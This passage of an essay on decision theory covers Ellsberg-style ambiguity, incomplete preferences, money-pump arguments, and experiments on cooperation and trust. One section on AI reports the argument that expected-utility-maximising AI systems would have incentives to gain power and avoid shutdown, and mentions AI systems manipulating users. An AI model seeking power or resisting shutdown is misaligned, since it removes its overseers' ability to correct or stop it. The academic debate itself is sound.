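| **Bet on red or yellow** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Bet on black or yellow** | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who goes by the lowest figure will therefore give the common answers.

Some reasons to do without exact probabilities don't involve urns. Adam Elga imagines a stranger who reaches into a bag and pulls out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This evidence hardly seems to support one exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

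The rule is very pessimistic, however. It gives the bet on black a value of 0, so someone who follows it would pay nothing for a ticket that might have a two-thirds chance of winning $100. One way to soften the rule is to take a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures. If the highest gets a quarter of the weight, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1/2. The common answers still follow, as they do whenever the highest figure gets less than half the weight.

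Another way is to leave out probabilities that have too little evidence behind them. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin describe a woman who can bet on any of three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which. If she had to give exact probabilities, she would presumably give each player one half. But it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match. She can justify this by considering only probabilities that are reliable enough and then applying the maximin rule, since in the other two matches these may include a probability near zero that her player wins.

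### Choosing between options one cannot rank

The student who could not rank nursing and furniture making has no single utility function. Decision theorists often represent her by a set of utility functions, each of which is one acceptable way of weighing what the careers offer. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. Under a simple rule that the economist Robert Aumann suggested in 1962, she may choose an option if she prefers no other available option to it. If she can have ordinary nursing, better-paid nursing or furniture making, she may take either of the last two, but not ordinary nursing, because she prefers the better-paid version.

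Isaac Levi's rule is stricter and permits only options that are best on at least one of the functions. Suppose the student could also teach woodwork to hospital patients. One of her two functions ranks nursing first, teaching second and furniture making last, and the other reverses that order. Aumann's rule permits her to teach, because neither of the other jobs is better than teaching on both functions, but Levi's rule does not, because teaching is not best on either.

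The philosopher Caspar Hare described a kind of case in which even the basic idea is puzzling. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes holds the offer of a nursing job and which the offer of a furniture job, and someone adds $500 a year to the offer in the left envelope. The left envelope has the higher expected utility on every utility function in the student's set, so both rules require her to take it. But she knows that, however the coin landed, she would not prefer the job on the left if she could see them both. It is then unclear why she has to take the left envelope. Defenders of completeness can use this as evidence that incomplete preferences are confused, although the student may find the choice between the careers just as hard afterwards.

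### Paying to go round in a circle

The argument from exploitation is clearest for transitivity. The tenant in the earlier example prefers the middle-sized flat to the small one and the large flat to the middle-sized one, but prefers the small flat to the large one. Suppose she lives in the small flat and a letting agent charges $10 for each move, which is too little to affect these preferences. She pays to move to the middle-sized flat, then to the large one, and then back to the small one. She is now $30 poorer and in the same flat as before, and the agent can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump.

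In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend all four axioms, and considers them compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence but less so for continuity. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) distinguishes the claim that the tenant's preferences leave her open to exploitation from the claim that this makes her irrational. Critics have disputed both claims.

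The obvious objection to the first claim is that the tenant could foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows about all three, and that refusing any of them ends the sequence. She can then use backward induction: once in the large flat, she would pay to return to the small one, so moving from the middle flat to the large one would lead her back to the small one. She prefers the middle flat to the small one, so she will pay $10 to move to the middle flat and refuse the next offer. She ends up with a flat she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

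But the agent can change the offers. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) describes a version in which the trader repeats any offer the customer refuses. He reports Wlodek Rabinowicz's result that she will then accept all three trades even if she uses backward induction. The tenant would reason that on the last occasion she will accept whatever the agent offers, since he always offers the flat she prefers to the one she has.

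If she refuses his first offer, she will still be in the small flat with two offers to come. She could then accept both and end in the large flat, or accept only one and end in the middle one. She prefers the large flat, so she would accept both. If she accepts his first offer, she will be in the middle flat with two offers to come. She could then accept both and end in the small flat, or accept only one and end in the large one. She prefers the small flat, so she would again accept both. Her first choice is therefore between the large flat for $20 and the small flat for $30. She prefers the small flat even at the higher price, so she pays $30 to end up where she began.

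This reply has the weakness that Sugden found in the Centipede game, because it relies on how the tenant would choose after an irrational step. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by using a sequence in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence.

The letting agent could ask the tenant for $10 to leave her in the small flat for good. If she declines, he offers her the large flat for nothing. If she declines that too, she can have either the middle flat or the small one for nothing. She would take the middle flat at that last step, but she prefers the large flat to the middle one, so she would accept the large flat when he offered it. She prefers the small flat to the large one even after paying $10, so she pays at the start. Yet she could have kept the small flat for nothing by declining both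 offers and then choosing it. Her reasoning doesn't require her to trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake, because if refusing to pay were rational, she would reach the offer of the large flat without having made one.

Foresight therefore does not protect people with cyclic preferences in general. Transitivity also excludes some preferences that are not cyclic in this way. Someone might be indifferent between rents of $900 and $905, and between $905 and $910, because $5 is too little to notice, yet still prefer $900 to $910. She has no reason to pay to swap options she considers equally good, so the ordinary money pump does not work on her. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to extend the argument to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them. That version depends on a principle about risk as well as on the person's willingness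 to trade.

### A draw followed by a choice

The corresponding argument for independence concerns choices people make after learning something. The economist Peter Hammond published a general version in 1988, and the Allais choices illustrate it.

Suppose someone draws a ticket for the woman with the risk function p² and tells her only whether it is one of tickets 12 to 100. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it isn't, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million amounts to option A, since she then gets $1 million whichever ticket is drawn, and planning to take the chance amounts to B. Before the draw she ranks A above B, by 1 to 0.9901, but she can foresee that she will take the chance if she reaches the later choice, because the million will then be worth 1 and the chance (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65.

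This makes her willing to pay for something she could have for free. Suppose that before the draw someone offers her a guaranteed sum in place of the whole arrangement. The sum is slightly below $1 million and has a utility of 0.995 for her. She will accept because she expects to end up with B, which is worth less to her. But she could have been certain of the full million by refusing the offer and taking the million at the later choice.

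An expected utility maximiser can't get into this position. For her, the difference in value between A and B before the draw is always 0.11 times the difference between the two options at the later choice, so the two differences always have the same sign.

The problem does not depend on this particular risk function. Someone else with the Allais preferences might take the certain million at the later choice. She will then have trouble with C and D, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. If she draws one of tickets 1 to 11, she faces the same later choice as in the other problem, between a million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she wants to take the million in one problem and the chance in the other, so if she chooses the same way both times, she will abandon one of her plans.

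So the argument needs her to choose the same way both times. Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which implies that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what she has already missed. On this view, what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid is irrelevant once she knows she doesn't have one of them. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this principle as the critical assumption in Gustafsson's pumps.

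Someone who accepts Allais's answers has grounds to reject the assumption that what might have happened stops mattering after the draw. She already believes that it can affect the value of a prize, and she may see no reason for that to change. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen defend her by appeal to resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan one judged best at the start, even when a different act looks better later. If she can do this, she takes the million as planned and loses nothing.

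Buchak also accepts that the woman would pay to avoid free information, because she would rather settle on A before the draw than find out about her ticket and then decide. Many people find this harder to defend than the loss of a little money. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way never has a reason to make such a payment. Buchak defends it by distinguishing what is rational for someone who wants to know the truth from what is rational for someone who wants to achieve her ends. The woman can admit that she would know more after the draw and still expect to do worse, by her present standards, if she decides then.

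### Swapping between options one cannot rank

Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

Suppose the student holds an offer of the better-paid nursing job, and someone offers her the furniture job in exchange. She has no preference between the two, so she may agree. They then offer her the ordinary nursing job in exchange for the furniture job. Again she has no preference, so she may agree. She now has the same nursing job she started with, but for $500 a year less, even though she never acted against a preference.

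The tenant's preferences gave her a reason to accept each swap, but the student's preferences also allow her to refuse. She can therefore avoid the loss if she has a suitable rule for choosing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed one, which Sami Petersen later worked out formally. Under this rule, she refuses any option that is worse than one she turned down earlier. If she has given up the better-paid nursing job for the furniture job, she will then refuse to swap the furniture job for ordinary nursing. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer ordinary nursing to furniture making.

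The same policy would be harder for the tenant to follow, because she would have to refuse a swap she wants. Once she has moved from the small flat to the middle one, she should refuse the large flat because it is worse than the small flat she gave up, even though she prefers it to the middle one. The woman in the Allais example similarly has to pass up an option she prefers at the time to carry out her plan.

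The policy requires the student to remember what she has turned down. Two students with the same preferences might both hold the furniture job and receive the same offer of ordinary nursing. The one who earlier gave up better-paid nursing must refuse, while the other may accept. This conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, because the better-paid job is no longer available to either of them. Gustafsson's opponents think this counts against the principle. They have a good case, since a person who remembers her earlier choices can avoid a loss without doing anything she disprefers, and it is hard to see why she should ignore those choices.

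Many decision theorists therefore follow Richard Jeffrey and, instead of completeness, require only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. The student meets this condition because she could come to prefer either career, but the tenant does not, because no further preferences would remove her cycle. Teddy Seidenfeld has also argued that sequential choices are a stronger objection to giving up independence than to giving up completeness. Theories that give up only independence fail his test, which concerns later choices between options the agent considers equally good.

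### Does a sure loss make someone irrational?

Even when a money pump works, the tenant can point out that no letting agent has ever used one on her, and she may avoid anyone who tries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets protect people who do not maximise expected utility, and by Sven von Widekind on how such preferences can survive evolution. The objection that cyclic preferences cost money depends on who is offering trades, and in many places they may cost nothing.

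Defenders of the axioms usually treat the pump as a way of showing that the tenant's preferences conflict with one another. If she acts on them at each step, she ends up in the small flat with $30 less, which she ranks below the same flat with the money still in her pocket. Her preferences would conflict even if she never met the agent. On this reading, the loss is evidence of a fault in her preferences, not the fault itself.

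But a sure loss is not always evidence of such a fault. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he will not stay with the sirens, whose song would change what he wants. The ropes cause him some discomfort and humiliation, which he could avoid by sailing past untied. He accepts this worse result because he predicts that, untied, he would not sail on. Most people think this wise. A maximiser of expected utility whose preferences are going to change may do the same.

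The woman in the Allais example can compare herself to Ulysses, because she pays to prevent a later choice that she now thinks worse. Her critics will answer that the sirens interfere with Ulysses, whereas she has only learned something about her ticket. Whether that difference makes her irrational depends on whether the prizes she has just missed may still count in her decision, a question that independence was supposed to settle. The argument against her is therefore weaker than the one against the tenant, whose preferences conflict even without a draw.

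### Will capable AI systems maximise expected utility?

The same arguments appear in debates about artificial intelligence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace one view to Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. On this view, sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because inconsistent preferences would leave them open to exploitation or guaranteed losses. If so, anyone who wants such a system to act on human values has to give it the right utility function. A mistake could be dangerous, because maximisers with many different utility functions have an incentive to gain power and avoid being shut down.

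Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems people cite do not establish this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not involve sure losses. Arguments that do often concern bets that exploit inconsistent degrees of belief, and these arguments do not constrain preferences. Adam Bales adds that behaving as a maximiser can have drawbacks and bring little benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that for many utility functions the necessary calculations are too hard for any realistic system, and that the prediction rules out little anyway, since one can describe even a system that does nothing as maximising some utility function. They suggest deliberately building systems with incomplete preferences. A system that had no preference between working on one task and another would have no reason to manipulate its users into giving it the easier one. But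 they acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a measure of how closely a system's choices follow expected utility, on a scale from random choice to always choosing the best option. Helzner tested two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on urns like Ellsberg's. GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely as he raised its temperature, which makes its output more random. On the urns, its score fell from about 110 to 52. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and the insurance test could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner warns against using the scores to rank the models by rationality. The scores also cannot show whether a model avoids unknown probabilities as Ellsberg's subjects do, because his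 method can count such caution as a pessimistic belief about the urn.

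## If each person maximises, why do people cooperate?

Two people who each maximise expected utility will both defect in a prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Yet neighbours lend each other tools, and firms send out goods before the customer has paid. Colman (2003) points out in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* that people also cooperate in laboratory versions of the dilemma more than strict rationality would permit, and earn more as a result.

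Rational choice theorists mostly reply that a game played once is a poor model of such cases. The neighbours will meet again, and a customer who doesn't pay will get a bad reputation. In the standard explanations, each person still maximises her own expected utility, and she cooperates because features of her situation give cooperation the higher expected utility.

### When there may be another round

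Suppose A and B play the dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, each player can see what the other did, and there is a fixed chance δ that they will play again. B follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever.

If A always cooperates, her expected total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she gets 5 in this round. B will defect from then on, so she can get at most 1 in each later round, and her expected total is

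5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. Defecting gains A 2 points now but loses her 2 points in every later round, so she gains nothing overall if she expects at least one more round on average, which she does when the chance of another round is at least ½.

B is in the same position, so if both use grim trigger, neither gains by switching strategy alone. The threat is also credible, because once either player starts defecting for ever, the other can do no better than defect too. Neither has to care about the other to cooperate. Backward induction cannot begin, because no round is known to be the last.

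Many other pairs of strategies are equilibria. If A and B both defect in every round, neither gains by changing, however likely another round is. They might instead settle into a pattern where A always cooperates and B defects every third round, so that A averages 2 points a round and B about 3.7. If both respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting for ever, and δ is high enough, A will accept this because her alternative is 1 point a round.

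The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible average payoffs that leave each better off than she could guarantee alone, which in this game means more than 1 each. So the theory explains how maximisers could cooperate, but it also permits almost any other behaviour. The economist Jean Tirole called this "an embarrassment of riches". Colman points out the underlying problem, which is that when results depend on several people, maximising expected utility is undefined until we add assumptions about what the others will do. The one-shot dilemma doesn't need such assumptions, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, but the repeated game does.

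### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that do well against a variety of opponents. Each entry was a program that played every other, and the highest total score won. Fourteen game theorists entered the first tournament, in which each match lasted 200 rounds. The second had 62 entries, some from readers of computer magazines, and each round had a 0.99654 chance of being followed by another. Tit-for-tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

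Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. But against any program that is never the first to defect, it earns 600 points, while two programs that always defect earn only 200 each. Tit-for-tat won on total points because it lost little to the aggressive entries and earned a lot from the many that would cooperate with it. If all the other entries had always defected, it would have come last.

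In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to its limited set of strategies, which left the game with many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. When Nachbar simulated a game of fixed length, other strategies eventually exploited the cooperative ones and drove them out, although partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

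Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If two players both use it and one defects by accident, they will take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round each instead of 3. If the chance of another round is above two thirds, the player who suffered the first defection would do better to overlook it. But tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if that chance is at least two thirds, since otherwise a player gains by defecting once and then making peace. So in almost every case where the threat of retaliation would deter a maximiser from defecting, a maximiser would not want to carry it out.

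People seem to adjust to this. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory research, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) discuss an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber in which errors sometimes changed subjects' moves. Strategies that tolerate a defection, or return to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for 47% of play without errors and 74% with them. Tit-for-tat fell from 15% to 7%.

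### What people do when the end is uncertain

Dal Bó and Fréchette also combined the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the match continued, and subjects played many matches with changing partners. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a match. The last row covers matches where a subject would do better to open by cooperating even if she thought her partner was as likely to defect throughout as to use grim trigger.

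| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation could not be an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation could be an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation was also better at even odds** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

As the theory predicts, people with some experience seldom cooperate where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. They also respond much more to the prospect of further rounds than beginners do. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

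But about half the subjects defected even where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and by the seventh match the rate in such games ranged from under 10% to over 80%, depending on the payoffs and the chance of another round. These results contradict economists' common assumption that players will settle on the best equilibrium available.

Much of the variation comes from uncertainty about the partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a three-quarters chance of another round, the expected totals for a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection are:

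| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger is better for a player than always defecting if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that her partner is using it too. If the chance of another round is only one half, she is merely indifferent between the two even when she is certain that her partner is using grim trigger. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in both games, but it is much riskier in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where a player needs little confidence that her partner will cooperate.

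The theory does not specify how confident a player should be, and people seem to learn this from experience. A subject whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open that way herself, even though she was probably playing with someone else.

Most subjects also seem to cooperate for the reason the theory gives. In 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers identified subjects' strategies, most were always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. In work by Dreber and others, most subjects said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. Subjects also did a separate task in which they could share money with someone who had no say in the split. The amount they gave predicted whether they cooperated only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

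### When everyone knows which round is the last

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared matches that ended at random with matches of a fixed, known length. Both lasted equally long on average, but people cooperated more when the ending was random. Backward induction implies that they should never cooperate when the length is known.

Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperation can't be rewarded or defection punished, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and it would apply equally if they knew they would play a thousand.

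This argument requires common knowledge of rationality. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can restore cooperation. Suppose A thinks there is some probability p that B is not a maximiser but someone who simply plays tit-for-tat. She could defect throughout, or she could cooperate until B defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Over ten rounds, her totals would be:

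| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A defects throughout** | 14 | 10 |
| **A cooperates until B defects or the last round** | 32 | 9 |

By cooperating, she risks 1 point for the chance to gain 18, which is worthwhile if the probability of that gain, p, is above 1/19, or about 5%. Over a hundred rounds, a probability of about 0.5% would be enough.

This also gives B a reason not to defect at once, even if he is a maximiser. If he defects when A has always cooperated, she will know that he isn't playing tit-for-tat and will defect for the rest of the match. If he imitates a tit-for-tat player, he can keep getting 3 points a round. Two maximisers may therefore cooperate until the last few rounds, when B's reputation is no longer worth protecting, as long as A isn't certain that B is a maximiser.

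The model fills the gap that Sugden found in backward induction, since it specifies what A should expect of a player who doesn't follow the argument. But the result depends on which kind of irrational player she has in mind. Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, with suitable assumptions about the players' doubts, long finite games can support as wide a range of behaviour as the folk theorem allows in endless ones. So to predict behaviour, a theorist needs independent evidence about what people suspect of each other.

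*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) examines how people play such games. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner. In the new experiment, subjects played up to 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. Each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the "difficult" version, someone who defected on a cooperator got 87 and left the cooperator with 5. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 63 and 22.

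The second column of the table shows how confident a player must be that her partner is using grim trigger for her to do better by using it too than by always defecting.

| | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
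| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from it. The games in the two middle rows require the same confidence, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly, although one was twice as long as the other. This is evidence against the common explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

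Even so, play slowly moves in the direction that backward induction predicts. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect for good, which at first increased cooperation in the early rounds. But someone who expects her partner to defect from round seven does best to defect from round six. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier with every ten matches played. The first kind of learning raises average cooperation and the second lowers it, which is why earlier studies seemed to conflict.

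Embrey and colleagues then simulated many more matches than the subjects had played, using a model of how each subject learned. First-round cooperation could stay above 80% in the easy eight-round game, but cooperation soon fell below 10% in the other three games.

These findings only partly support the 1982 model. People cooperate early and defect near the end, and some are more cooperative than others. But removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation broke down. Subjects also changed their expectations from one match to the next, which the model doesn't describe.

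Experiments with the Centipede game give similar results. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), two players took turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pile of money, which ended the game, or passing. If the players know everything about each other, all the standard equilibrium concepts predict that the first player will claim the larger share at once. The subjects did not play this way, and McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that uncertainty about one another might explain why. EconPort, an online library for teaching economics, describes how this could work. If some people pass because they are altruistic, a selfish player can gain by passing too, much as B could in Sugden's version of the game.

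Passing may also be a mistake or a way of trying out the game. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) had subjects play ten rounds of each version and found that play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster.

### Changing partners, reputation and sanctions

Many people, such as traders who sell to different customers every day, cooperate with partners they may never meet again. A cheated customer may be unable to retaliate, but he can warn others. In *Rational Models*, Raub (2017) describes a related case in which each co-author of a paper may be tempted to leave the work to the rest. If they are all permanent members of one department, they will probably work together again, and their colleagues may hear who did nothing. Someone who neglects this paper may then find it harder to get help with the next.

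In theory, cooperation can survive even without gossip. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a small enough group of anonymous players can sustain it if everyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. Defection then spreads until it reaches the person who began it, and fear of this can deter her.

Experiments give this idea little support. Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss a study by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which anonymous subjects changed partners at random within groups of 6 or 14. Cooperation could be an equilibrium, but it soon fell to about the level expected in one-shot games. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found much more cooperation in groups of four, though with payoffs at which many people would cooperate even in a single meeting.

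In Camera and Casari's experiment, subjects cooperated more when they could see who had done what. In the second round of a match, 89% cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62% with one who had defected. When they kept the same partner, 96% cooperated if that partner had cooperated with them and 40% if the partner had defected. So people punish those who have cheated others, but they react more strongly when they have been cheated themselves. A list of everyone's actions without names helped less, because nobody could tell whom to punish.

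A sanction can make cooperation the better choice even if the players never meet again. With the usual payoffs, a fine of more than 2 points for every defection is enough, whatever the other player does. But somebody has to impose the fine, and if that takes time or money, a maximiser will do it only if she expects to gain from it later or someone pays her. Among private individuals, the explanation therefore usually depends on repetition again. In some experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, subjects could pay to punish their partners. They cooperated more than subjects without this option but earned no more on average, and those who cooperated and never punished did best. Courts and police avoid the problem by paying people to enforce the rules. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) surveys models of this kind alongside models of networks and public records, and emphasises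 that the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

### Strangers who meet once

None of these explanations covers two anonymous strangers who will never meet again and whom nobody will reward or punish. Yet Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) report that cooperation is common in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the one-shot experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected, between 5% and 42% of subjects, depending on the payoffs, still cooperated the seventh time they played.

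Some of this cooperation is probably a mistake, because it usually declines with practice. But confusion alone would not explain why so many experienced people cooperate when they lose little by it. If mutual cooperation still earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, but a lone defector gets 3.4 and a lone cooperator 0.6, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that about 43% of people would cooperate over six one-shot games. Defection still dominates, as it does with payoffs of 5 and 0, but people respond to how much they stand to lose by cooperating.

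These results count against the assumption that people maximise only their own earnings, but not against expected utility theory itself. Experimenters pay subjects money, and someone who cares about what her partner receives may get more utility from mutual cooperation than from taking the largest payment. She is then not in a prisoner's dilemma. But this explains little unless we can say in advance what people care about besides their own earnings.

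Other evidence suggests that such concerns are weak. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let subjects choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Subjects were more likely to defect in the last round, and only a small percentage cooperated in it even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Most of the others had apparently been cooperating for the sake of later rounds.

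When both players in a prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time, we cannot tell why someone defects. She may want the highest payoff, or she may be willing to cooperate but afraid that her partner won't. To distinguish greed from fear, experimenters often use a trust game, in which one player decides whether to risk trusting the other, who then decides how to respond.

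## Can expected utility explain why people trust strangers?

Someone who pays a seller before the goods arrive, or lends a drill to a new neighbour, will be worse off if the other person is dishonest. Rational choice theorists usually treat such a decision as a bet on what the other person will do. If they are right, people should trust a stranger on the same terms as they would accept a lottery.

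### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman gave the best-known version of this idea in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). A trustor decides whether to rely on a trustee, who can then repay her trust or betray it. Let p be her probability that he will repay it, G what she gains if he does, and L what she loses if he doesn't, both compared with not trusting him at all. She should trust him when

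pG > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > L/(G + L)

Suppose a stranger will buy a $20 lamp only if the shopkeeper lets him take it home today and pay tomorrow. The lamp cost her $15, so she gains $5 if he pays and loses $15 if he doesn't. She should agree only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is above 75%. If the lamp had cost her $10, any chance above 50% would be enough.

When G and L are differences in utility, Coleman's condition is expected utility theory applied to a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery with two possible results. It predicts that people will trust more readily when repayment is more likely, when they have more to gain and when they have less to lose, and that cautious people will demand better odds. If the trustor cares only about what she ends up with, she should not care whether a person or a roulette wheel determines the result.

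The condition doesn't specify where p comes from. Coleman built his theories on a deliberately simple picture of the individual as "unsocialized, entirely self-interested, not constrained by norms of a system" (quoted in Raub). Such a trustee will keep the money whenever he can without consequences, so a trustor who knows this should set p at zero and never trust him. The condition can therefore explain trust between strangers only if trustors believe that some strangers are not like that, and it doesn't explain why they would believe it. It also assumes that the trustor has considered the risk. Rompf (2012), in *Trust and Adaptive Rationality*, points out that people often notice they were vulnerable only after someone has let them down.

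The political scientist Russell Hardin offered one source for p in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On his account, which he called encapsulated interest, I trust you because I think my interests are part of yours, usually because you want our relationship to continue. This requires more than interests that happen to coincide. A bus driver and her passengers all want to arrive safely, but she would drive just as carefully if the bus were empty. A mechanic who depends on regular customers has a reason to care whether their brakes work, because he wants to keep their business.

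Hardin's account predicts that people will trust particular people in particular matters, and will trust them most when those people value the relationship. It therefore explains the same cases as the repeated games in the previous section, but it gives people no reason to trust an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. Hardin also thought trust was a belief about someone, not a choice, and he criticised theories that equate it with a gamble. He could therefore say that a person who hands money to such a stranger is being generous or taking a chance rather than trusting him. That reply would be consistent with his definition, but it wouldn't explain why she hands over the money.

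### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed an experiment that ruled out continuing relationships and reputation. The trustor and the trustee each received $10. The trustor could send any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The trustee then decided how much to return. They played once, and the procedure concealed each person's choices even from the experimenters. If the trustor sent everything, the trustee would have $40, and returning half would leave each of them with $20, twice what they started with. But a trustee who wants only money returns nothing, so by backward induction the trustor should send nothing.

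Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Twenty-four trustees returned some money, and the average return was $4.66, so the average trustor lost about 50 cents. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) notes that trustors also lost money in many later experiments. If people saw the game only as an investment, they would be repeatedly making bad investments.

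In 2011 Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined 162 versions of the trust game, with more than 23,000 players. On average, trustors sent about half of what they had, and trustees returned about 37% of what they could have. When the experimenter triples the money sent, a trustor breaks even if a third of the tripled amount comes back, so sending money was close to a fair bet. Trustors in Africa sent less than those in North America.

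Berg and colleagues also ran a version in which new players first saw how earlier pairs had behaved. They concluded that seeing this history could strengthen the link between trust and repayment. A replication, *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, found weaker and more mixed effects.

None of these results refutes Coleman. A trustor who loses money may have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly, or she may have overestimated how much people return. To test his condition, we need to know what trustors expect and what odds they would accept.

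### Comparing trust with a lottery

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning collected both figures in two studies published in 2009. They used a simpler game in which the trustor had $5 (€7.50 in the second study) and either kept it or gave all of it to the trustee. The experimenters quadrupled any money she gave, and the trustee could keep the whole $20 or return $10. Participants estimated the chance that a trustee would repay them. They also stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet the same amount on a double-or-nothing lottery.

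These two numbers are enough to determine whether someone should trust. Let q be the lowest chance she would accept in the lottery. At that chance she is indifferent between betting and keeping her money, so

q × u($10) + (1 − q) × u($0) = u($5)

If she believes the trustee will repay with probability p, trusting him has an expected utility of

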